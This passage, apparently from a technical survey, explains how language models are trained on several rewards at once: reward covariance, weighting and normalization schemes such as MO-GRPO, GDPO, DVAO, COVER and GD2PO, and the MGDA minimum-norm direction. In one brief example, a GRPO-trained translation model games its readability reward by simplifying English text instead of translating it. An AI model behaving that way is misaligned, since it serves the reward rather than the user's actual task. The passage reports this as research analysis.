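where s̄ is the average score under p. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by r_m(y) and summing over all outputs gives

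change in average r_m ≈ η Cov(r_m, s)

With many prompts, the change is the average of these covariances, each computed within one prompt.

If s is a weighted sum of rewards, s = Σ_j λ_j r_j, then Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j). The term λ_m Var(r_m) is never negative, so a reward falls only if its weighted negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh its own weighted variance. In the four-answer table, adding the two advantages gives 0, 1, −1 and 0. This total has a positive covariance with accuracy and none with brevity, so to first order the step raises accuracy and leaves brevity unchanged, even though the two rewards have a correlation of −0.71.

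The law assumes that training can change each output's probability separately. Lu and Jiang also prove it for the case where each output has its own parameter and training takes a natural-gradient step, which accounts for how the parameters affect the output probabilities. But a neural network's outputs share parameters, so making one answer more likely changes the probability of others. The law omits this effect, which reversed the sign of the cosine in the earlier example.

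Estimating the covariance takes little extra compute because it uses only the scores of rollouts that training has already produced. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so COVER, Lu and Jiang's reweighting method based on the law, uses a moving average.

### A worked example with two answers

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that gives only two answers to a prompt. Suppose one is long and correct, the other is short and wrong, and the model gives each half the time. The combined score is 0.4 × accuracy + 0.6 × conciseness, so the correct answer scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6.

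If p is the probability of the wrong answer, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05

With η = 1, the law gives a fall in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.45. The exact update adds η(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2 to the log-odds of the wrong answer, which lowers accuracy to 0.450. After ten such steps, accuracy has fallen to 0.12, while the average combined score has risen from 0.50 to 0.58.

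By then the covariance has shrunk to −0.02, because the model almost always gives the same answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that a decline is nearly over. The decline also depends on the reward weights. If they are equal, both answers score 0.5 and the step changes nothing.

### How well the law fits real training runs

Lu and Jiang recorded covariances during training with equal weights and compared them with the change in test scores. The table adds four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), PKU-SafeRLHF (safety), MBPP (programming) and XSum (summaries of news articles). The IFEval figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

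| Dataset and reward | Mean covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.0144 | 0% | 0.08 → 0.85 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.0001 | 29% | 0.39 → 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 0.0000 | 44% | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| IFEval, helpfulness | 0.0003 | 42% | fell by 0.04 |
| MBPP, programs that pass | 0.0081 | 0% | 0.57 → 0.42 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.0004 | 2% | 0.24 → 0.05 |

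GSM8K fits the law well. The covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it levelled off.

Lu and Jiang's main supporting case is IFEval. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04, while the share of instructions followed rose by 0.19. But the law concerns the mean covariance, which was slightly positive for helpfulness, and the fall was only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 0.03 between runs.

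The 42% share of prompts with negative covariance may mostly reflect a weak relationship between helpfulness and the combined score. If the true covariance on a prompt is zero, a noisy estimate will be negative about half the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness had negative covariance on a higher share of prompts, and its score didn't move. Helpfulness on the same dataset rose sharply even though its mean covariance was slightly negative.

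The law also misses some large declines. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, yet its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, coverage, which measures how much of a reference summary the model reproduces, collapsed as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. The mean covariance was positive on both MBPP and XSum.

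Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law describing one small step rather than a whole run. This explains them only partly, because many small steps that each raise a reward should add up to an increase. On MATH-500, accuracy rose before it fell, so an average over the run could hide a change of sign. This is less likely on MBPP, where the pass rate never rose above its starting value.

Shared parameters could explain the MBPP result. Suppose the model already solves an easy problem every time, so only the length of its answers varies. Training on that problem makes the model write shorter programs, and the habit may carry over to harder problems that need more code. The brevity reward's covariance with the pass rate is zero on the easy problem and can be positive on the hard ones, so the law doesn't predict this effect. The inner product ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ would capture the effect, because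 it includes the inner products between rollouts for different prompts. A developer could test this explanation by computing the cosine between the brevity gradient on the easy problems and the accuracy gradient on the hard ones.

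## Repairing the weighted sum first

The simplest repair is to change the sum's weights, either once before training or repeatedly during it. Other repairs redefine the rewards, normalize each one separately or drop some rollouts. Most of these methods combine the rewards before computing a gradient, so a training step still needs only one backward pass.

### Choosing better fixed weights

In the running example, with g1 = (4, 0), g2 = (0, 1) and g3 = (−0.6, 0.8), the equal-weight sum opposes reward 3 because g1 is so long. If g1 has weight w and the others keep a weight of 1, the inner products of the sum with g1, g2 and g3 are

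16w − 2.4, 1.8 and 1.8 − 2.4w

The sum stops opposing g3 once w is 0.75 or less. If w falls below 0.15, however, the sum opposes g1 instead.

Dividing each gradient by its length gives w = 0.25, which is inside this range and produces the same alignments as before: 0.217, 0.976 and 0.651. A developer can measure the lengths on one mini-batch and apply the resulting weights to the advantages, so that later steps don't need separate gradients.

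Weights that work on one mini-batch may fail on the next. Suppose the developer chooses w = 0.5. If only the length of g1 changes on the next mini-batch, the sum opposes g3 again when that length is 8 and opposes g1 when it is 1. Changes of this size are plausible over a training run, because a reward's gradient shrinks when almost every rollout gets the maximum reward.

Measuring the gradients' lengths at every step solves this problem but takes one backward pass per reward. It also doesn't correct for the angles between gradients, so even a sum of unit-length gradients can oppose a reward. Rescaling also amplifies noise, because a reward whose scores vary on only a few prompts has a short, unreliable gradient that counts as much as the others after rescaling.

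Some trade-offs also can't be reached with any fixed weights, as Lu and colleagues argue. Suppose training could produce three models, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. None of them is better than another on both rewards. With weights w and 1 − w, the third model always totals 0.4, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the third. The argument holds only if training can't produce a mixture of the first two models, because a model that behaved like each of them half the time would score (0.5, 0.5) and beat the third on both rewards.

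Weights may also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues report in *GDPO* that the model may keep improving the easy reward even if the hard one has a larger weight. They recommend conditioning the easy reward on the hard one, so a rollout earns the easy reward only if it reaches a threshold on the hard one. In their tests, this improved the hard reward more than a larger weight did.

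Conditioning can turn a conflict into agreement. If the long correct, medium correct, medium wrong and short wrong answers in the earlier group earn brevity rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, accuracy and brevity have a correlation of −0.71. If wrong answers instead earn nothing for brevity, the brevity rewards become 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the correlation rises to +0.58. But the model then learns nothing about brevity from problems it never solves.

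### Normalizing each reward separately

When GRPO adds the raw rewards, the reward with the most variable scores has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove this for very large groups of rollouts. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of reward i, σ the standard deviation of the total, and X_i the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The correlation between reward i and GRPO's advantage is

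(σ_i² + X_i) / (σσ_i)

GRPO's advantage is the total reward, shifted and rescaled, so reward i has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this correlation is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward then has very little effect on which rollouts the model learns to repeat.

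MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within each group of responses and then adds the resulting advantages. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.45 for five. A reward's units no longer matter, because multiplying all its scores by a positive constant leaves its advantages unchanged.

When rewards are correlated, the correlation between reward i and the combined advantage becomes (1 + Z_i)/√(K + Y), where Z_i is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards and Y is the sum of all the Z_i. This correlation is negative if Z_i is below −1, so equal influence doesn't guarantee that every reward improves.

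Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English to Japanese, using one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for how easy the text is to read (jReadability). GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were:

| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
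| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, and GRPO improved readability while lowering accuracy. In one case, its model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO avoided this, but its win rates are hard to interpret. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it won 88.8% of comparisons even though BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge must have preferred these translations for reasons that the two rewards hardly measure.

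Normalizing the total reward also discards information, which is the main argument for *GDPO*. In its example with two rollouts, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the total rewards are (0, 1) or (0, 2). Normalizing each reward before summing makes the advantages for (0, 2) twice as large as those for (0, 1).

Separate normalization can't recover information that cancels in the sum. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, in which the first two satisfy only reward 1 and the third satisfies only reward 2. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Normalizing each reward separately gives nonzero advantages, but each rollout's advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also sum to zero.

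GDPO uses the same sum of advantages as MO-GRPO, then normalizes it across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. The sum already averages zero in every group, so this step only divides all the advantages by the same number. This changes the gradient's length but not its direction, apart from the effects of clipping.

Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It also kept more answers within the length limit. In five runs of tool-calling training on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO reached higher rewards than GRPO for both correctness and format.

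Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. In *GD2PO*, Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on API-Bank, a test of tool calling. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three rewards, 60.7% of its calls were correct with GDPO and 56.9% with GRPO. With two rewards, GDPO did worse than GRPO, at 55.4% compared with 57.1%.

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and short answers. GDPO lowered the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 25.8% to 13.4%, while a weighted sum of rewards raised it to 39.0%. A plain weighted sum of separately normalized advantages scored 38.8%, so separate normalization probably didn't cause the collapse. A possible cause is GDPO's batch step, which divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. If the scores within most groups are identical,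 that standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the remaining advantages large.

Advantages on the same scale can also produce gradients of different sizes. Consider an example with four rollouts, where s_i is the direction that makes rollout i more likely and all four s_i have the same length. The accuracy advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the clarity advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Both lists are normalized, and they are uncorrelated with each other. The two correct answers resemble each other, with a cosine of 0.6 between their directions, and so do the two wrong answers, with the same cosine. All other pairs are at right angles.

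The squared lengths of the accuracy and clarity gradients are then proportional to 4 + 4(0.6) = 6.4 and 4 − 4(0.6) = 1.6. The accuracy gradient is twice as long because similar rollouts have the same accuracy advantage and reinforce each other, while their clarity advantages partly cancel. A developer who normalizes the advantages still has to measure the gradients to see whether one dominates.

### Changing the weights during training

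Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adapt the weights as training proceeds. For developers who already know their priorities, they keep the chosen weights and multiply the combined reward by a factor that depends on recent progress:

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

ΔHV is the hypervolume that the newest checkpoint adds. The hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that at least one checkpoint matches or beats. Suppose an earlier checkpoint scored (0.8, 0.5) on two rewards, which covers an area of 0.40 measured from (0, 0). A new checkpoint at (0.6, 0.7) adds 0.12, so the factor is 0.68. If a checkpoint adds nothing, the factor is 0.5.

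They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on conciseness and clarity. Under REINFORCE, the factor raised accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805 and clarity from 0.977 to 0.988, and shortened the average answer from 837 to 827 tokens. Each figure is an average over the run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.788.

The factor is the same for every reward and every rollout in a step, so it can't resolve a conflict. Under REINFORCE it only changes the size of the update. Under GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yet in the accuracy-focused GRPO runs, accuracy was 0.850 with the factor and 0.832 without it. Unless the implementation departs from the usual formula, this difference is variation between runs, and it is as large as the gain under REINFORCE.

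Their other method needs no chosen priorities and does change the balance between rewards. It uses the per-reward gradients to estimate how much training on each objective contributes to overall improvement, then shifts weight towards the objectives that contribute most. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved better trade-offs than three sets of fixed weights. Lu and Jiang, who both worked on the method, later tested dynamic weighting on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and found almost no benefit. Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.361, against 0.359 for equal fixed weights.

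DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization) instead sets new weights for every prompt from the spread of the scores. If σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k within the group, the weight on its advantage is

w̃_k = w_k σ_k / Σ_l w_l σ_l

Jiang and colleagues reason that a reward with more variable scores carries a stronger learning signal. Ichihara and colleagues take the opposite view, and either can be right, depending on why the scores vary. A 0-or-1 reward varies most when the model succeeds half the time, which is when comparing rollouts is most informative. But scores can also vary because the reward is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this case with 50 possible actions and three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO was slow to learn the two less noisy rewards or failed to learn them, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

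DVAO is closer to an ordinary weighted sum of rewards than its formula suggests. Since σ_k A_k is just the reward minus its group mean, the combined advantage equals

(r_sum − mean) / Σ_l w_l σ_l

where r_sum is the weighted sum of the rewards. GRPO has the same numerator but divides by the standard deviation of the total. Within a prompt, DVAO therefore multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same factor, and the high-variance reward dominates just as before. In GDPO's two-rollout example, DVAO also gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages.

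DVAO changes the influence of each prompt. For two rewards with equal w_k σ_k and correlation ρ, the factor is √((1 + ρ)/2). It is 1 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.38 if their correlation is −0.71. DVAO thus reduces the influence of prompts on which the rewards conflict, much as CorrGRPO does.

The table gives average accuracy on the five mathematics tests and, in brackets, the share of answers within the length limit.

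| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 39.9% (77.8%) | 52.6% (63.5%) |
| Weighted sum of rewards | 39.0% (96.4%) | 46.3% (98.7%) |
| Weighted sum of advantages | 38.8% (96.2%) | 45.4% (98.8%) |
| DVAO | 42.2% (99.9%) | 47.5% (99.9%) |

DVAO beat both weighted sums on each model. On the larger model, however, training for length as well as accuracy with the weighted sum of rewards had lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and DVAO recovered only about 1.2 of them.

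COVER, Lu and Jiang's method, raises the weight on a reward when that reward's covariance with the update signal is too low. At each training step it does the following for every reward m:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between the reward and the rollouts' advantages, after adjusting the advantages for clipping and for how much the model has changed since it produced the rollouts. Average over the prompts to get c_m.
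2. Update the moving average, c̄_m ← (1 − τ)c̄_m + τc_m.
3. Compute the shortfall below a chosen target c*_m, δ_m = max(c*_m − c̄_m, 0).
4. Update u_m ← u_m + η_λ δ_m and set the weight to λ_m = exp(u_m).

Suppose the target is 0.20, the moving average is 0.10 and η_λ is 0.1. The weight then grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. A weight never falls, but its share of the total can fall if other weights grow faster. The target has to be positive because a reward can decline while its covariance is still above zero, as happened in the cases where the covariance law's prediction was wrong.

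On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy and ran three seeds for each setting:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

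The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. The accuracy gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which is promising but not conclusive with three seeds. The covariance normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so with those targets COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A simple schedule that steadily increases this weight might work as well.

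Lu and Jiang compared COVER on IFEval with a version that fixed the weights at COVER's averages. The share of instructions followed was 0.714 with COVER and 0.676 with the fixed weights, which they take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed weights gave higher helpfulness (0.764 compared with 0.729), so the two methods may only have reached different trade-offs.

COVER works best when a reward declines slowly. On MBPP, the programming dataset, it raised the final pass rate from 0.424 to 0.475, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, coverage of the reference summary fell to 0.053 with COVER and 0.054 with equal weights. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, during which COVER raised its share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. The share did not reach 68% until coverage had finished falling.

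The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but with a target of 0.40, accuracy had dropped to 0.160 by step 210. All these results use the unclipped policy gradient. Under GRPO, COVER only matched equal weights on all three models Lu and Jiang tried.

### Filtering and ranking the rollouts

*GD2PO* keeps the weights fixed and removes rollouts on which the rewards disagree. The strict version sets a rollout's combined advantage to zero if one reward gives it a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one. The softer version removes the rollout only if its SNR score, the share of the signal left after opposing advantages cancel, is at or below a threshold.

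The method then multiplies the prompt's update by the fraction of rollouts that remain. Liu and colleagues justify this with a simple model in which the κ remaining rollouts make independent contributions with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is then √κ|μ|/σ, so prompts with fewer remaining rollouts are less reliable and should count less. The reduction is steep because the sum already has fewer terms. If half of the rollouts remain, the expected update is a quarter of its size with all of them.

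Filtering can remove the signal that the model needs. Both the strict filter and the softer one, at a threshold of 0.5, remove all four of the earlier mathematics answers, even though the ordinary sum of their advantages would have trained the model purely on accuracy. Xu and colleagues found similar losses in practice on a tool-calling task. With two rewards, 23% of the rollouts that the strict filter removed contained exactly the right calls, and with three rewards, 27% did.

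Filtering can also leave a group's remaining advantages with a nonzero mean. The part of the gradient that all the rollouts share then no longer cancels, so the update may make all answers to a prompt more likely or all of them less likely.

On API-Bank with two rewards (correctness and length), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made 62.9% of its calls correctly after training with the strict filter, 61.6% with GDPO and 61.2% with GRPO. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points, so the gain over GDPO is within the usual variation between runs. The strict filter also had the highest average on the other two models with two rewards. With three rewards, the softer filter did best on all three models, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which version to choose.

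The filter also improved results on helpfulness and harmlessness. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score was 5.70 with the strict filter, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO. The same reward models supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

GPDPO, which Xu and colleagues propose, recovers some of the lost signal by comparing rollouts in pairs. It keeps the strict filter and looks for pairs in which one rollout Pareto-dominates the other and the filter has removed at least one of the two. For each pair, it adds the loss

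−log sigmoid(β[u(better) − u(worse)])

where u is the average change in the log-probability of a rollout's tokens since the model produced it. Minimizing the loss makes the better rollout more likely relative to the worse one. If the filter kept one of the two, the loss treats that rollout as a fixed reference and changes only the other. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and gave the pairwise loss a weight of 0.1 beside the usual policy-gradient loss.

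The four mathematics answers give two such pairs, each with a correct and a wrong answer in the same style. GPDPO therefore restores the accuracy signal that the filter removed, without favouring either style.

On API-Bank with correctness and length rewards, Qwen3-1.7B made 65.0% of its calls correctly with GPDPO, 62.5% with GD2PO, 61.0% with GDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. GPDPO's lead over GD2PO was 15 of the 597 questions. On Qwen3-4B, it led the best baseline, GDPO, by three. Each result comes from a single evaluation of one selected training run, so the leads, especially the smaller one, could easily be chance.

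An ablation supports the idea that dominance matters. When Xu and colleagues ranked the pairs by total reward instead of by dominance, the share of correct calls on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD2PO's share. Ranking by total reward reintroduces the trade-offs, because a rollout can rank higher despite being worse on one reward.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of rewards grows. If K rewards are independent and never tie, the probability that one of two rollouts dominates the other is 2^(1−K). This is 50% for two rewards, 25% for three, and about 6% for five. GPDPO may therefore have few usable pairs when there are many rewards.

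## Computing the minimum-norm direction

An update with fixed weights can avoid lowering any reward on one mini-batch but lower one on the next. Even when the gradients have equal length, their sum can oppose one of them. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes new weights on every mini-batch, using both the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. Its update direction d is the minimum-norm direction, which is the shortest weighted average of the per-reward gradients.

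*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) presented the method for design problems with several criteria. For example, *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs* (Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri, 2014) used it to tune the frequency and amplitude of a control source in a simple flow model, to reduce a cost function at several points in time at once. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) brought the method to deep learning and trained single networks on 2 to 40 tasks.

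### The algorithm step by step

On each mini-batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the per-reward gradients g_1 to g_K. The developer may also divide each one by its length.
2. Fill in the K × K table of inner products, M_jk = ⟨g_j, g_k⟩.
3. Find the weights α_k, all non-negative and summing to 1, that minimize ‖Σ α_k g_k‖². This squared length equals Σ_j Σ_k α_j α_k M_jk.
4. Set d = Σ α_k g_k and move the parameters to θ + ηd.

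The third step uses only the table. With five rewards the table has 25 entries, however many parameters the model has.

For two gradients, the squared length is a quadratic function of a single weight. Setting its derivative to zero gives the weight on g1:

α = ⟨g2 − g1, g2⟩ / ‖g1 − g2‖²

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the algorithm replaces it with 0 or 1, respectively. The weight on g1 is 0, and d equals g2, when ⟨g1, g2⟩ is at least ‖g2‖². This happens when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and g2 is much shorter.

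For more than two rewards, Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe method, starting from equal weights. Each round finds the gradient that has the smallest inner product with the current weighted average and shifts weight towards it. The two-gradient formula determines how much weight to shift.

With the gradients of the running example scaled to length 1, the first round moves 22% of the weight to reward 1, changing the weights from a third each to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The second round moves weight to reward 3 and gives (0.41, 0.22, 0.37). The exact answer is (0.5, 0, 0.5), but the weight on reward 2 takes many rounds to disappear. Sener and Koltun report that in their experiments the solver needed a modest number of rounds and had a negligible effect on training time.

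### Why the direction opposes no reward

The weighted averages of the gradients fill a region called the convex hull. With three gradients, this region is usually a triangle with a gradient at each corner. The minimum-norm direction is the point in the convex hull closest to the origin.

Starting from d, move a fraction t of the way towards any gradient g_k. The new point, d + t(g_k − d), is still a weighted average of the gradients, so it can't be shorter than d:

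‖d‖² + 2t⟨d, g_k − d⟩ + t²‖g_k − d‖² ≥ ‖d‖²

Subtracting ‖d‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨d, g_k − d⟩ ≥ 0. Therefore, for every reward,

⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖²

*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) gives a short version of the same argument, treating d as the projection of the origin onto the convex hull.

The gradients with positive weight satisfy this with equality. Since d = Σ α_k g_k,

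‖d‖² = Σ α_k ⟨g_k, d⟩

The right side is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least ‖d‖², so it equals ‖d‖² only if every number with positive weight equals ‖d‖².

If d isn't zero, a small enough step along it therefore raises every reward. If d is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the parameters are Pareto-stationary. The inequality also shows whether the solver has finished. After the two Frank–Wolfe rounds above, the smallest inner product (0.19) is less than the squared length (0.30), so the solver needs more rounds.

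When all the gradients have length 1, dividing the inequality by ‖d‖ shows that every alignment is at least ‖d‖. No other direction has a higher worst-reward alignment. To see this, let e be any vector of length 1. Its smallest alignment can't exceed a weighted average of its alignments, so

min_k ⟨g_k, e⟩ ≤ Σ α_k ⟨g_k, e⟩ = ⟨d, e⟩ ≤ ‖d‖

The length of d is therefore the largest alignment that any update can have with its least-aligned reward gradient on that mini-batch. For K unit gradients at right angles to each other, this length is 1/√K, or 0.447 for five rewards.

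Zhao and colleagues used this method with unit-length gradients for their measurements on the image generator. The proof guarantees that the worst-reward alignment is at least as high as under the weighted sum, so only the size of the increase is an empirical finding. The low variance across rewards also follows largely from the method, because all rewards with positive weight have the same alignment.

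A higher worst-reward alignment is not evidence that the model trains better. When Lu and Jiang tested MGDA on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy still fell from its peak while conciseness and clarity improved.

### The running example

The gradients are g1 = (4, 0), g2 = (0, 1) and g3 = (−0.6, 0.8). Scaling them to length 1 changes only the first, which becomes (1, 0). The point halfway between (1, 0) and g3 is (0.2, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.2. Its inner product is 0.2 with each of those two gradients and 0.4 with g2. No inner product is below the squared length, so (0.2, 0.4) is the minimum-norm direction.

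| Update direction | Weights on g1, g2, g3 | d | Alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw gradients | 1, 1, 1 | (3.4, 1.8) | 0.884, 0.468, −0.156 |
| Sum of unit gradients | 1, 1, 1 | (0.4, 1.8) | 0.217, 0.976, 0.651 |
| Minimum norm, unit gradients | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447, 0.894, 0.447 |
| Minimum norm, raw gradients | 0.156, 0, 0.844 | (0.117, 0.675) | 0.171, 0.985, 0.685 |

Reward 2 has zero weight but the highest alignment, because a step that improves both rewards 1 and 3 also improves reward 2. Removing reward 2 from training wouldn't change the direction. Adding a copy of an existing reward wouldn't change it either, whereas in a weighted sum that reward would count twice.

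To first order, making reward 3 rise instead of fall reduces the total gain by about a fifth. With η = 0.01, the equal-weight sum of raw gradients raised the total of the three rewards by about 0.148. A step of the same length along (0.2, 0.4) raises the rewards by about 0.069, 0.034 and 0.017, a total of 0.120.

### Raw gradients or unit gradients

With the raw gradients, the two-gradient formula gives g1 a weight of 3.4/21.8, or 0.156, and g3 the remaining 0.844. The inner products of d with g1 and g3 are both 0.470, so a small step raises rewards 1 and 3 by the same amount. But g1 is four times as long as g3, so its cosine with d is a quarter as large, 0.171 compared with 0.685. Short gradients therefore dominate the minimum-norm direction, the opposite of what happens in a weighted sum.

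Chen writes the minimum-norm problem in a second form that makes this easier to interpret. With the sign changed for rewards, d is the vector that maximizes

min_k ⟨g_k, d⟩ − ½‖d‖²

For a step of a given length, the algorithm maximizes the smallest absolute gain in any reward if it uses raw gradients, or the smallest cosine between the step and any reward's gradient if it uses unit gradients. Raw gradients are a reasonable choice if one unit of each reward is worth about the same to the developer, but this is rarely true of rewards as different as legible text and general image quality.

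Raw gradients also cause problems when the model has almost mastered a reward. If nearly every rollout earns full marks for clarity, the clarity gradient is very short and almost entirely determines d. If every rollout in the mini-batch gets the same clarity score, the clarity gradient is zero, so the shortest weighted average puts all the weight on clarity. Then d is zero, and training stops for the other rewards too.

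Scaling each gradient to length 1 prevents this, but it amplifies noise, as it does in a weighted sum. A zero gradient can't be scaled to length 1, so the program must leave that reward out of the calculation for that mini-batch.

Software packages differ in which version they run. LibMTL, an open-source library of multi-task training methods, offers three kinds of gradient normalization for MGDA but applies none by default, so its default setting doesn't give the direction with the highest worst-reward alignment. Fiorini and colleagues discuss a version of MGDA that rescales the gradients, and call the choice of scaling factors very important but arbitrary.

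For two unit gradients with cosine c, the formula becomes

α = (1 − c) / (2 − 2c) = 1/2

The minimum-norm direction for two unit gradients is always their average, whatever the angle between them. With two rewards, a developer can therefore get the same direction without a solver by dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results. The solver makes a difference only with three or more rewards, so a test of whether it helps needs at least three.

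The length of this average is √((1 + c)/2), so the step shrinks as the conflict grows, from 0.447 at a cosine of −0.6 to 0.1 at a cosine of −0.98. Using unit gradients also removes the original scale of the update, so Zhao and colleagues multiply d by the average length of the raw gradients.

### Where the guarantee ends

MGDA computes the weight on each reward from the gradients alone, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy can't give it more weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, object that MGDA may therefore settle at an arbitrary Pareto-stationary point that doesn't reflect the trade-off the user wanted.

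The algorithm also stops at any Pareto-stationary point, even if some rewards could still improve without lowering the others. On the four mathematics answers from the first section, the opposing conciseness and clarity gradients give d = 0, so the model is not updated. An equal-weight sum of the advantages would still train it on accuracy.

Mini-batch gradients rarely cancel exactly, because a few vectors in a space with billions of dimensions almost never do. Near a Pareto-stationary point, d becomes very short and its direction depends largely on sampling noise.

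The guarantee covers only small steps. Suppose that the gradients are exact and that L is the fastest rate at which any reward's gradient changes as the parameters move. A step along the minimum-norm direction of the raw gradients then raises each reward by at least

η‖d‖²(1 − Lη/2)

If d isn't zero, every reward rises as long as the learning rate η is below 2/L. If the gradients are first scaled to unit length, the limit for reward k becomes 2‖g_k‖/L, so as η increases, the guarantee fails first for the rewards with the shortest gradients.

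An optimizer that rescales each parameter's share of the step can also weaken the alignment. For example, if it kept only the signs of d and moved every parameter by the same amount, the direction (0.2, 0.4) would become (1, 1), and the alignment with g3 would fall from 0.447 to 0.141. AdamW rescales less drastically, but it can change the alignments in the same way.

### Bias from noisy mini-batches

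The proof applies to the measured gradients, which are only estimates of the true ones. Let e_k be the error in the measured gradient of reward k. A step in Chen's proof implies that the inner product of d with the true gradient is at least ‖d‖² − ‖e_k‖‖d‖, so the guarantee that d does not oppose reward k holds only if e_k is no longer than d. For five measured gradients of unit length at right angles to each other, d has length 0.447. If the error in one of them is as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, the error has length 0.71 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the reward may still rise.

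In a weighted sum of gradients with fixed weights, the noise averages out over many mini-batches, but this isn't true of the minimum-norm direction, because its weights are computed from the same noisy gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points to the two-gradient formula, in which the weight is a nonlinear function of the gradients. The average of the weights over many mini-batches therefore generally differs from the correct weights for the average gradients.

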